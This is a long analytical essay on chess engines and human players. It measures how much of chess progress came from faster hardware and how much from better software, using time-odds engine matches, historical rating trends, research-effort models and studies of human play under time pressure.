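The other half of Christiano's design was harder to carry out. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Hippke and Christiano both wanted to use Fritz, but its early versions could not communicate with modern testing software. Hippke instead chose Rebel 6, a later version of the program that won the 1992 world computer championship.

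Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish on the same computer. It could not be rated from this result because the Elo formula gives an infinite difference for a score of zero. The two programs are 1,129 points apart on published lists, and for that gap the formula predicts about one draw in 330 games.

In a longer run on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and still won none. This puts Stockfish 13 about 930 Elo ahead. By Hippke's estimate, the server gave Rebel about 200 times as much computation as a Pentium 90 from 1994, yet its rating rose by less than 300 points. The gain is approximate because it relies on ratings from two separate lists.

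Slowing Stockfish down gave a more direct answer. Rebel matched Stockfish 13 when Rebel examined 16 million nodes per move and Stockfish examined 20,000, a ratio of 800 to one. The work per node differs between the two programs, but the ratio in time was about the same, with Rebel taking 21 seconds per move and Stockfish 0.026 seconds.

Hippke also played Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. Hippke estimated that desktop processors of similar price became eight times as fast over the same eight years, so by this measure software improved four times as much as hardware. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less and expected longer games to give a similar result, but the Stockfish project's later tests suggest that the factor would have been larger.

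Matches on two different machines gave similar results, though over fewer games. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, responded to a grandmaster who had said that engines were improving only because computers were. Silver ran Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine of 2006, on a four-core desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long to reach a depth of 20 plies on the phone as on the desktop. Komodo won four games and drew two.

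The score implies a lead of 280 Elo, but with only six games the true lead could be as low as 100. Readers also questioned the factor of 50. One pointed out that desktops are only eight to ten times faster than phones on general benchmarks, although another had timed chess engines on both and measured a factor of 41. A third asked whether a program from 2006 could make good use of a processor from 2014. Shredder might have needed a different version to benefit fully from the faster machine.

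*The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (Kovaci, 2026) tested a larger handicap by giving Houdini 6.03, a top engine of the late 2010s, a hundred times as much time as a field of modern engines. Houdini scored 202.5 points from 400 games, just over half. Stockfish 17 beat it by 12.5 to 7.5, but 20 games are too few to show how large Stockfish's advantage was. In a single game in November 2025, discussed by forum member Ajedrecista, Stockfish 17.1 beat Stockfish 1.9.1 even though the old version had about 120 times as much time.

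### Fruit against Stockfish

Roman Zhukov ran a match with a much larger handicap in 2020. Fruit 2.1, one of the best engines of 2005, had 140 minutes a game plus 40 seconds a move. Stockfish had eight seconds a game plus 0.04 seconds a move. This Stockfish was a development version from April 2020, a few months before the project adopted its neural network. Both engines ran on one core of the same processor and started from positions four moves into grandmaster games. The table shows averages from Zhukov's results in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020).

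| | Fruit 2.1 | Stockfish (April 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time per game | 10,292 s | 9.2 s |
| Nodes per move | 275 million | 187,000 |
| Nodes per second | 1.79 million | 1.36 million |
| Search depth | 18.6 plies | 16.3 plies |
| Transposition table | 256 MB | 8 MB |
| Wins | 11 | 52 |

The other 37 games ended in draws. Fruit had about 1,100 times as much thinking time. It also examined more positions a second, so it searched about 1,470 times as many positions.

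Stockfish won 52 games and drew 37, scoring 70.5 points out of 100, which gives it a lead of 400 × log10(0.705/0.295), or 151 Elo. With only 100 games, the margin of error runs from about 100 to about 210 Elo. Stockfish was almost certainly the stronger player under these conditions, but the match gives only a rough estimate of its lead.

Zhukov tried only one handicap, so we also don't know how much time Fruit would have needed to match Stockfish. At 275 million nodes a move, the formula Laskos fitted to Houdini gives a gain of about 48 Elo per doubling. If Fruit gained as much, it would have needed at least three more doublings, bringing it to more than ten thousand times as many nodes as Stockfish. This is a guess, because nobody has measured how much Fruit gains from extra nodes at that level.

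Fruit lost even though it searched more than two plies deeper on average and skipped far less of the tree. The most likely explanation is that Stockfish judged positions better and used its few nodes on the lines that mattered.

Zhukov chose the limit of 187,000 nodes because a computer examining about 1,000 positions a second would get through that many in three minutes. He noted that the program Chess 4 examined about 700 positions a second on a CDC 6600 mainframe in 1975. Stockfish was therefore playing at roughly the speed of a 1970s mainframe and beating Fruit, a leading program of 2005, which ran on much faster hardware. Fruit's computer was probably only a few times faster than the ones it was written for, so the result can't be explained by running an old program at speeds far beyond those it was designed for. In Christiano's terms, this is closer to the old-hardware match than to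 the new-hardware one.

Czub and other TalkChess members argued in October 2025 about what the match proved. A member posting as syzygy thought it settled whether software had improved. He or she reasoned that single processor cores had become less than ten times as fast between 2005 and 2020, while Stockfish had overcome a speed handicap of more than a thousandfold. The programmer Christopher Whittington agreed with Czub that newer hardware had made much of this software possible. He added that a fast search can work out things about a position that a programmer once had to write in by hand.

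The match answers part of Whittington's objection, because Stockfish ran very slowly and used only eight megabytes for its transposition table, a small fraction of the two gigabytes that syzygy's computer had in 2005. But its developers had needed fast computers to test their improvements. syzygy accepted this, and added that Fruit had also contributed, because its author had published the code and later programmers learned from it. An engineer sent back to 2005 with a copy of Stockfish would have had a huge advantage, but without the copy would have had to discover the improvements on slower machines.

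### Why the handicap grows with longer games

The matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 are the best evidence on how the required handicap changes. The two versions are only three years apart, but Stockfish's developers played about 72,000 games under each set of conditions. In the table, Stockfish 17 gets 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move in the short games and six times as much in the long games. The numbers are Stockfish 17's lead in game pairs, where 100 points mean ten pairs won for each one lost.

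| Time for Stockfish 14 | Short games, lopsided openings | Short games, level openings | Long games, lopsided openings | Long games, level openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Stockfish 17 | 185 | 155 | 221 | 205 |
| 4 times as much | 40 | 23 | 98 | 100 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | −11 | 69 | 68 |
| 8 times as much | −17 | −38 | 50 | 48 |

For the short games, interpolation gives a handicap of about 6.5 on lopsided openings and 5.2 on balanced ones, which fits the developers' figure of 6.

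The same results show how they could have extrapolated to a factor of 16 for the long games. Giving Stockfish 14 eight times as much time instead of four reduced Stockfish 17's lead by 48 points on lopsided openings and 53 on level ones. The remaining leads were 50 and 48 points, so another doubling with the same effect would bring both close to zero. If the trend continued exactly, they would reach zero at factors of 16.5 and 15.0. If extra time helps Stockfish 14 less and less, as it does in every long series of doublings, the true factor would be higher than 16.

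A fixed speed advantage would not produce this pattern. Suppose Stockfish 17 played exactly as Stockfish 14 would on a computer six times as fast. With 10 seconds it would play like Stockfish 14 with 60, and with 60 seconds it would play like Stockfish 14 with 360. Stockfish 14 would then need six times as much time to match it in games of any length. In the long games, however, Stockfish 14 had six times as much time and still lost about five game pairs for each one it won.

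Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds is about as strong as Stockfish 14 with one minute, and Stockfish 17 with one minute is about as strong as Stockfish 14 with 16 minutes. Stockfish 17 therefore gained about as much strength from a sixfold increase in time as Stockfish 14 did from a sixteenfold increase.

Some of this could come from more selective search, which saves a larger share of the work as searches get deeper. In Stockfish's single test searches, version 14 needed 24 times as many nodes as version 17 to reach depth 40, and 62 times as many to reach depth 49. But between depths 18 and 27, the ratio ranged from 3 to 4.5, with no clear upward trend. At a million positions a second, version 17 would reach about depth 18 in the short games and the low twenties in the long ones. At these depths, the saving in nodes doesn't seem to explain why the handicap almost tripled. Better choices about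 which moves to skip, and better evaluation, probably account for more of the increase.

### Christiano's reading of the results

After seeing Hippke's graphs, Christiano compared the version of Fritz that won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship with Stockfish 8. He preferred Stockfish 8 to a newer version because it had no neural network and so stored less of the computation used to develop it.

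By his reading, someone with modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Someone with the original Fritz and modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost, because computing had become so much cheaper. At the 1995 level of play, hardware had therefore improved several times as much as software.

The answer changes if the goal is to play at the level of 2015. Modern hardware helps an old program only a limited amount, and Christiano thought that old algorithms basically couldn't be scaled up to modern strength. Rebel's 930-point deficit on a modern server supports this. Kominek's curves suggest that old versions of Stockfish would eventually approach the same limit as new ones, so old programs may be able to reach modern strength with enough computation. In practice this matters little, because Fruit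 was still well behind with 1,470 times as many nodes, even though its opponent was running far below its normal speed.

Christiano read his factor of 50 off graphs, and the conversion to old hardware could be wrong by a factor of a few. The figure also depends on which winner is used for the comparison, and he noted that it would be much more extreme with Deep Blue, which used far more computing power than Fritz. He used the figure to estimate the advantage an AI project would gain from better software alone.

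A reader who replied to Christiano suggested a rough formula for the whole pattern:

Elo = log(log(compute)) + time,

leaving out all the constants. The first term is the gain from hardware, and its double logarithm makes each doubling of compute worth less than the one before. The second term is the gain from software, which rises at a steady rate. If computers improve exponentially, we can choose units of time so that compute equals e^t. Then log(compute) is just t, and the formula becomes log(t) + t. Its rate of increase is 1/t + 1, with the 1/t coming from hardware and the 1 from software.

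Hardware therefore contributes more while t is below 1, and software contributes more afterwards. The formula leaves out the constants, so it can't be used to date this change. But it shows how hardware could dominate the early history of chess programs and software could dominate later, without either changing pace.

The formula also implies that the speed advantage an old program needs to match a new one grows with compute. If better software adds a fixed amount to the rating, the old program must multiply the logarithm of its compute by a fixed number to catch up, which means raising its compute to a fixed power. Suppose Stockfish 17 examines 250,000 nodes a move in the short games and Stockfish 14 needs six times as many to match it. In games six times as long, the formula predicts that Stockfish 14 would need nearly eight times as many nodes as Stockfish 17. The measured handicap rose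 more than that, to about 16.

The prediction is in the right direction but too small, probably because real engines' returns diminish faster than a double logarithm implies. Under the formula, the gain from a doubling should fall by about half between 2,000 and 2 million nodes a move. Houdini's gain fell by about three quarters, from 303 Elo to 79.

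## Hardware and software in the record since 1957

Computers and chess programs have both improved almost continuously since the first complete programs ran in the late 1950s. Several researchers have used this record to estimate software's share of the progress, and their estimates range from about an eighth to about a half. The matches at unequal speeds suggest that software's share was larger still for modern levels of play. In a match, the tester can hold the hardware fixed and change only the program, whereas both changed at once over the historical record.

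### Computing power as the explanation

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and search speeds for programs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program ran on an IBM mainframe, to 2019. For programs up to 2006 they used results against people, and for later ones results from the World Computer Chess Championship. On average, ratings rose by 37.6 Elo a year and the number of positions examined per second by 38 percent a year. They then fitted a straight line to 31 of the programs:

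rating = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second).

Each tenfold increase in speed goes with a gain of 242 Elo, or about 73 per doubling. Speed accounts for 88 percent of the variation in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues attribute only the remaining 12 percent to other factors, including better algorithms. They note that IBM's Deep Blue team used a similar figure, expecting 200 Elo from each tenfold increase in speed, when it planned the hardware it would need to beat Kasparov.

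The leading teams of the 1980s and early 1990s relied on speed. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) lists the top programs of the period. Belle and Hitech had special-purpose hardware, Cray Blitz ran on a supercomputer, and ChipTest and Deep Thought used a move generator designed by Feng-hsiung Hsu. The best programmers also tended to have the fastest machines, so it is hard to tell whether programming skill or machine speed mattered more.

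Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports that two of these teams made opposite forecasts in 1990. Hsu's team projected that a successor to Deep Thought, searching 14 or 15 plies, would reach a rating of 3400. Hans Berliner's team, which had built Hitech, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but its rating was only 2700 to 2750 on a chart from 1998. The extra speed was enough to win the match, but it raised the rating far less than Hsu's team had expected.

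### Two trends that rise together

When ratings are regressed on computing power, the estimated effect also includes gains from anything else that improved over the same years. Suppose that a tenfold increase in speed adds 100 Elo and that programmers separately add 20 Elo a year. If speed grows 38 percent a year, it takes about seven years to grow tenfold, and better software adds another 143 Elo in that time. A plot of ratings against speed would therefore show a gain of 243 Elo per tenfold increase.

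Now suppose that a tenfold increase in hardware speed adds 200 Elo and programmers add only 6 Elo a year. The plot again shows 243, even though software produced less than a fifth of the progress in this case and about 60 percent in the first.

Only programs that used unusually large or small amounts of computing power for their time can separate the effects of hardware and software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) give a rule of thumb for this problem in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure research progress. If two possible causes have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is multiplied by 1 − ρ². In Thompson and colleagues' data, the year alone accounts for 88 percent of the variation in computing power, so 1 − ρ² is about 0.12. Their 31 programs are therefore about as informative for separating hardware from software as four programs whose computing power was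 uncorrelated with their year.

The handheld program Pocket Fritz was unusually slow for its time. Regan rates players by comparing their moves with the choices of a strong engine, Rybka 3, so he can compare machines that never met. By this method, Deep Blue played at 2850 (±190) against Kasparov in 1997, and Pocket Fritz played at 2905 (±165) in a 2009 tournament. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second and Pocket Fritz about 20,000. According to Thompson and colleagues' line, a program ten thousand times slower should be 968 points weaker, but Pocket Fritz's moves were about as good as Deep Blue's.

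Thompson and colleagues tried to rule out a spurious correlation by comparing changes in rating with changes in computing power. The estimated gain fell from 242 to 93 Elo per tenfold increase, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explained only 3 percent of the variation. They note that the test is demanding because programmers may need time to take full advantage of new hardware. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the figure of 242 includes the programmers' later work. In their conclusion, they credit the progress to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is a much weaker claim than saying that algorithms contributed only 12 percent.

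Thompson and colleagues base their main argument that computing power caused the progress on experiments and spending rather than statistics. Engineers in all five fields they studied have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results, and organisations have spent heavily on it. In chess, the doubling experiments show that speed helps, but not how much of the historical rise it caused. Thompson and colleagues concede that the argument from spending is weaker for chess after 1997. The cost of the hardware peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, while ratings kept rising. In its first match with AlphaZero, Stockfish 8 examined 70 million positions a second, about a third of Deep Blue's speed.

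The straight line also suggests that software was improving. Any single program, like Houdini, gains less from each further doubling of speed once it is past the steepest point of its curve. Yet a straight line fits Thompson and colleagues' data well across a hundred-millionfold increase in speed, most likely because programmers kept replacing their programs with better ones before the gains from speed ran out.

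A single line also gives the same answer for every level of play, while the answer from matches at unequal speeds depends on the level. For 1990s strength, Hippke estimated in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* that better software saves two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, and Christiano concluded that hardware had improved even more than software. For 2015 strength, software had improved more than hardware, because old programs fall short of that level even with far more time.

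### A steady trend with one jump

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) estimated that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and that roughly half of this came from hardware. Grace generally took the total progress and subtracted what faster hardware should have added, so the result depends heavily on how much a program gains from each doubling of speed.

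At Thompson and colleagues' growth rate, speed doubles about every 26 months. If each doubling adds 60 Elo, a figure Grace found in forum folklore, hardware adds 28 Elo a year, or just over half the total yearly gain. At 30 Elo per doubling, hardware's share falls to 28 percent. At Newborn's figure of 100, it rises above 90 percent.

Grace was sceptical of the highest estimates. Newborn and the chess master David Levy had argued in 1991 that each extra ply of search added 200 Elo. Their evidence was that, between 1978 and 1989, the best programs had gained 200 Elo for each ply that faster hardware had added. Grace thought this implausible because it would mean that eleven years of programming had contributed almost nothing. Among later programs run on equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 Elo stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

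Subtracting the rating gain due to hardware from the total gain is an unreliable way to estimate software's contribution, partly because the two numbers often come from different pools of players. Belle's gains from extra depth came from games against copies of itself, while the ratings of the best programs in those years came mostly from games against people. If speed helps a program more against its own copies than against people, the subtraction underestimates software's contribution.

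The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which rates programs by playing thousands of games between them on standard computers, provided a more direct test when it changed its hardware in 2008. The new machines had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 Elo. Grace used another rating list to estimate the effect of the extra cores and the new operating system, leaving 0 to 30 Elo for the doubling of processor speed, at most half of the folklore figure. Grace called the estimates of hardware's share "very noisy", and the evidence is also consistent with a share well above or below a half.

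AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the SSDF's ratings for jumps. The best program's rating rose almost in a straight line from 1984 to 2018, with no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, equal to about four years of progress, came in 2008, when the SSDF introduced its new computers and Deep Rybka 3 reached the top of the list. Ratings on two other lists also rose sharply at around the same time with no change in hardware, so Rybka must have caused part of the jump.

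These data end before Stockfish adopted NNUE, but that jump too was worth only about two years of ordinary progress.

The record before 1984 is much less reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. It starts with a rating of about 800 for Bernstein's program in 1957 and ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2's SSDF rating of 2902 passed Kasparov's record. The average gain was 43 Elo a year. However, the first rating comes from a chart that gives no sources, and the last comes from games between programs.

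The total improvement can be steady even if hardware and software each improve unevenly. The SSDF's computers got faster in steps, and its list ranks whichever program was best at the time. The trend helps predict the next few years of ratings, but it can't show what would have happened if either hardware or software had stopped improving.

### An exchange rate between Elo and speed

Erdil and colleagues also expressed better software as a saving in computing time, for successive versions of Stockfish between 2013 and 2024, but they used a formula instead of matches at unequal speeds. They treat a version that is ΔE Elo stronger than another as

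exp(ΔE/142.987)

times as efficient. A lead of 99 Elo therefore means that the newer version needs half as much computing power to play equally well, and a lead of 329 means that it needs a tenth. The constant comes from Stockfish's data on the value of small speedups. It agrees with the project's figure of 1.4 Elo for each percent of extra speed in one-minute games. By this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year.

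Erdil and colleagues wanted to know how this growth depended on research effort. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of computers that volunteers lend to the project. As their measure of effort, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. Their model comes from the economist Charles Jones:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ.

Here A is the program's efficiency, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The left side is the rate at which efficiency grows. The larger β is, the faster improvements become hard to find as the program gets better. A larger λ means that extra effort speeds up progress more.

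The ratio r = λ/β gives the long-run returns to research. If effort grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency eventually grows by 10 × r percent a year. Erdil and colleagues added random variation to the model, allowing for sudden jumps such as the arrival of NNUE. They estimated β at 0.476 and λ at 0.392, which makes r about 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

Dividing the 55 percent annual growth in efficiency by the 23 percent annual growth in testing is simpler and gives 2.4, but this method works best when both series have settled into steady growth, and Stockfish's apparently hadn't. With r at 0.825, testing that grows by 23 percent a year would eventually support only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency. If the model is right, Stockfish's progress will slow unless testing grows faster.

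All of this assumes that doubling the speed is always worth 99 Elo. We can check this by applying the formula to experiments in which the tester doubled the speed. Houdini gained 303 Elo when its limit rose from 2,000 to 4,000 nodes a move, which would translate to an eightfold improvement in efficiency under the formula. It gained 78 Elo when the limit rose from 4 million to 8 million, which would translate to a factor of 1.7.

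The formula does better on some comparisons between versions. Hippke's factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, released eight years apart, is equivalent to 54 percent a year, almost exactly Erdil and colleagues' figure. But for Stockfish 17's lead of about 165 Elo over version 14 on lopsided openings, the formula gives a factor of 3.2, while the Stockfish project's figures are 6 in short games and 16 in long ones. Doubling Stockfish 14's time in these matches gained it much less than 99 Elo, so it needed more doublings to make up the difference.

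The exchange rate also affects the estimate of r. If a doubling is worth fewer than 99 Elo, the same rating gains represent more doublings of efficiency, and r rises in proportion. At 73 Elo per doubling, which the old Stockfish gained in one-minute games, r would be about 1.1. At 38, which Stockfish 14 gained from each doubling of time in the long games against version 17, r would be about 2.2. The data therefore can't show whether efficiency grows faster or slower than research effort in the long run, because the answer depends on how much time the engines have. Erdil and colleagues warn that a software improvement can save a larger share of the computing power in large applications than in small ones, so no single number fully describes efficiency.

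### Whether hardware made the software possible

The effort in Erdil and colleagues' model itself uses hardware, since every Fishtest result requires thousands of games. When the Stockfish developers measured the value of individual search methods, 20,000 games gave a margin of error of 3 Elo. Reducing the margin to 1 Elo would require nine times as many games, or 180,000, which would take a single processor core two months at about half a minute a game. A computer from the mid-1990s was about a hundred times slower by Dailey's estimate, so it would need around 17 years to play the same games with the same number of nodes. A programmer of that time could not have detected most of the small improvements that Stockfish has accumulated.

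The TalkChess debate over the Fruit match, in October and November 2025, also concerned how far this dependence goes. Czub suggested running a modern engine on a 6502, an 8-bit processor used in early chess computers, with 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 of working memory. Its opponent would be a 1993 program that Ed Schröder wrote for the same processor. Czub thought that if the modern engine didn't fit in that memory, its advantage might come from hardware rather than software. syzygy replied that by this reasoning software had never improved at all, because the programmers of the 1980s also had an unfair advantage over Alan Turing in 1948.

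Whittington agreed that the 6502 was a poor test, because it couldn't multiply. He proposed matching an older program against a Stockfish without a neural network, with only 64 kilobytes for its tables, and expected Stockfish to win. To show why he still gave hardware most of the credit, he imagined somebody with much more memory extending the tables of perfect endgame play from ten pieces to eleven, and asked whether that would be progress in hardware or in software.

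Nobody in the discussion ran Whittington's match, but Stockfish lost only a little strength with a one-megabyte transposition table, which suggests that memory during play was not the main factor.

Czub had a stronger point about ideas that were impractical on older machines. One of his examples was bitboards, which store the squares occupied by each type of piece as a single 64-bit number. Regan traces this idea to the late 1950s, but it became clearly better than the alternatives only when processors could handle 64 bits at once. A program could then update a rook's possible moves along a row in two machine cycles. But Grace estimated that moving from 32 to 64 bits added only about 30 Elo, or less than a year of progress.

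syzygy credited the internet, as well as fast test games, with enabling much of the progress in software. In an interview that Grace quotes, Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, credited two open-source engines and online discussions with many ideas that programmers once had to invent for themselves. Grace looked for a matching acceleration in the ratings and didn't find one. Ratings on the lists rose steadily for decades, jumped in 2008 and then changed little until 2013, although some lists may have adjusted their rating methods in the last few years of that period.

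Kominek saw merit in both positions. He called the relationship a "causal loop" and doubted that anyone could fully separate its parts. The matches at unequal speeds measure how well the finished program plays, while Czub and Whittington were asking what was needed to create it.

Erdil and colleagues' estimate of λ gives a rough idea of how strongly Stockfish's progress depended on testing, and unlike r it doesn't change with the exchange rate between Elo and speed. With λ at 0.392, a tenth as many tests a day would have slowed progress to about 40 percent of its actual pace at any given level of efficiency. The link is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but causation may partly run the other way, because developers probably submit more tests, and volunteers lend more computers, when there are promising ideas to try.

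## Human players given more or less time

A fast AI with human-level judgement would resemble a person with more time on the clock, so human games are in one way more relevant than matches between engines. Strong players gain roughly 100 Elo from each doubling of their time between rapid and classical chess, and more at blitz speeds. These measurements come from games in which each player had between five minutes and two and a half hours.

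### Errors in fast and slow games

When both players have less time, both play worse, and the results may look much the same as in slower games. Ratings from fast games therefore can't show how much worse the players get, so researchers examine the moves instead.

In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst studied six editions of an annual grandmaster tournament in Monaco. Players had less than 30 seconds a move on average in these rapid games, compared with about three minutes in classical games between the same people. A chess program checked every move and counted it as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. It found 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in the rapid games and 5.02 in the classical ones. With more than six times as long to think, the players made only about a quarter fewer blunders per move.

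Chabris and Hearst considered the difference substantial and took it as evidence that looking ahead matters more than earlier psychologists had claimed. Gobet drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, arguing that if skill depended mainly on search, such a large cut in time should have raised blunders by more than 36.5 percent. He also objected that the program caught only gross mistakes, while top players often lose through many small ones that add up. He added that nobody could judge the size of the increase without knowing how often weaker players blunder.

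Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, rates chess play by the quality of the moves. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, which he wrote with Guy Haworth, describes an early version of the method. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) gives his preliminary result for the Melody Amber tournaments in Monaco, where the quality of play was 200 to 210 Elo lower than in classical games. A player with a lead of that size scores about 76 percent, so the seemingly modest rise in blunders went with a large loss of strength.

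*A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) gives figures for two common fast formats. The last column of the table, calculated from those figures, shows the gain per doubling of time between each format and the slower one above it.

| Format | Time for 60 moves | Loss compared with classical | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 150 min | – | – |
| Rapid (15 min plus 10 s a move) | 25 min | 240 Elo | 93 Elo |
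| Blitz (3 min plus 2 s a move) | 5 min | 575 Elo | 144 Elo |

Both losses have a margin of error of about 25 Elo. That puts the gain per doubling between about 83 and 103 Elo from rapid to classical, and between about 130 and 160 from blitz to rapid. The true uncertainty is larger, because Regan's results vary between events. His 2018 article gives a loss of 280 to 290 Elo for the World Rapid Championships, which use the same time limit as the rapid games in the table. That loss would mean about 110 Elo per doubling, so a fair range for rapid to classical is 80 to 110.

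Like engines, people therefore gain less from each doubling of time as games get longer. At the slow end, the chess master Greg Shahade estimated that cutting classical time by 25 to 30 percent would lower playing strength by a little over 30 Elo points, and Regan thought this was about right. That is roughly 60 to 85 Elo per doubling, but the figure rests on an experienced player's guess.

These are averages, and individuals may differ. Magnus Carlsen won the rapid tiebreak of the 2018 world championship with moves that Regan rated at 2945, higher than his moves in the match's classical games. The margin of error was 190 points. Regan conceded, in reply to a reader, that a player's moves tend to look better when the opponent puts up little resistance.

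Practice can partly substitute for extra time. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked Monaco games for blunders with a stronger engine, Rybka 3. In the rapid games, blunders fell from 7.21 per 1,000 moves in 1993 to 1998 to 5.84 in 2002 to 2007. They attribute the fall to players getting used to deciding faster after the World Chess Federation shortened most tournament games from 2000. The players' average rating also rose by almost 100 points, though the researchers put this down to a general rise in ratings. Whatever the cause, blunders at the same speed fell by about two thirds as much as they did in Chabris and Hearst's data when players had six times as long.

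### How much skill survives at speed

Gobet's argument with Chabris and Hearst goes back to de Groot, who found that world-class players didn't consider many more moves than weaker experts but noticed the promising ones sooner. He judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long, or seven and a half doublings. De Groot compared how people thought about positions, not match results, so this is only an informal counterpart to the time-odds matches between engines.

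Gobet and Herbert Simon later studied Garry Kasparov's exhibitions against national teams, in which he played four to eight opponents at once. They concluded in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) that Kasparov was only slightly weaker in these games than in tournaments. Gobet afterwards reported that his median performance rating was 2682 and that the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points.

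Other psychologists used blitz tournaments. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Burns reasoned that five minutes for a whole game leaves little time to search, so if players differ mainly in how well they recognise patterns, their blitz results should closely follow their overall ratings. Blitz and standard results do correlate highly, but *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes the assumption that blitz players have little or no time to calculate.

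A high correlation also wouldn't show that time matters little. If every player lost exactly 575 Elo in blitz, the correlation would be perfect, but they would all be playing far worse. Recognition could explain most of the difference between players even if extra time made each of them much stronger.

Strong and weak players might not gain equally from extra time. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), van Harreveld and colleagues tested whether strong players depend more on fast processes such as recognition. If they do, extra time should help them less. Regan's figures show no obvious difference. Players rated 2000 to 2200 at a 2024 senior team championship played at a level of 2175 overall, and at 1540 when they had three minutes or less on the clock. The 635-point drop is close to his general figure for blitz, but the 1540 estimate has a margin of error of 280 points.

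### Why longer thinking can go with worse moves

In the same senior championship, players performed at a rating of 3235 on moves they made within ten seconds and 1460 on those that took five to ten minutes. The pattern was similar among children under eight at a world championship for young players. Their average rating was 1596, but they played at 2860 on moves that took at most ten seconds and at 650 on those that took five to ten minutes. This does not mean that limiting these children to ten seconds a move would make them play like world champions.

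Players' slow moves can be less accurate than their quick ones even when extra time helps, because players choose to think longer in hard positions. Suppose half the positions in a game are easy, and a player finds the best move in 90 percent of them within ten seconds. In the hard half, the player finds it 30 percent of the time in ten seconds and 45 percent of the time in five minutes. A sensible player spends ten seconds on each easy position and five minutes on each hard one. The quick moves are then right twice as often as the slow ones, even though the extra time raises the player's overall success from 60 to 67.5 percent.

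Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, examined 80,359 moves from 1,592 classical games between players rated at least 2500. They excluded each player's first fifteen moves, which often come from memory, and counted a decision as good if it matched Stockfish 14's first choice. Players spent an average of 2.7 minutes per move and matched the engine 56.5 percent of the time. Among moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of a match.

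Sunde and colleagues then allowed for the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. They measured difficulty by how many nodes Stockfish needed to reach a depth of 24 and by how much better the best move was than the second best. The figure fell to 1.6 points a minute. It is unsurprising that it didn't disappear, because a position that is easy for an engine may be hard for a person. Regan gives the example of a position where no immediate mistake would have done much harm, but the player had to choose among many unattractive moves.

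To account for the pattern, Sunde and colleagues use a drift-diffusion model, in which a player gathers evidence about two moves until it favours one strongly enough. The evidence after time t is

Z = δt + αB,

where δ is how clearly the position favours one move, B is random noise and α is the size of the noise. The player decides when Z reaches an upper or lower limit. In a clear position δ is large, so the evidence reaches the correct limit quickly. A long think therefore suggests that the evidence was weak, and this can outweigh the benefit of having gathered more of it.

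The time left on the clock is a better guide to the value of time, because a player doesn't choose it afresh for each position. Among moves that took equally long and were equally difficult by these measures, the chance of a match was 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra ten minutes on the clock. This small effect excludes the main benefit of having more time left, which is being able to think longer.

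Sunde and colleagues also suggest, on weaker evidence, that thinking longer doesn't help players find the best move in complex positions. The drop in quality for slow moves was larger in complex positions when they counted how often players chose the engine's move, but the pattern reversed when they measured how much each mistake worsened the player's position.

In an earlier study, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), the same three economists, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, used an engine restricted to roughly human strength as a benchmark. They compared its moves and the human players' moves with the choices of a much stronger engine. When players had less time left, they departed from the restricted engine's choices more often and played worse. When they decided quickly, they also departed from those choices more often, but played better. The economists attribute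 the better play on quick decisions to intuition and experience, which let a person see at once some moves that an engine of similar strength would miss.

Players also seem to know roughly when more thinking will help. Lichess describes a study by Russek and colleagues (2025) of 12.5 million games from its site. For each position, they compared the winning chances of the move Stockfish would choose after a shallow search with those of the move it would choose after a deep one. People thought longer in positions where the deeper search made more difference.

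In simple endgames, extra time may matter very little. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports a study of human errors in which time pressure had almost no effect unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. The difficulty of the position mattered much more. But here too, the players had chosen how to use their time earlier in the game.

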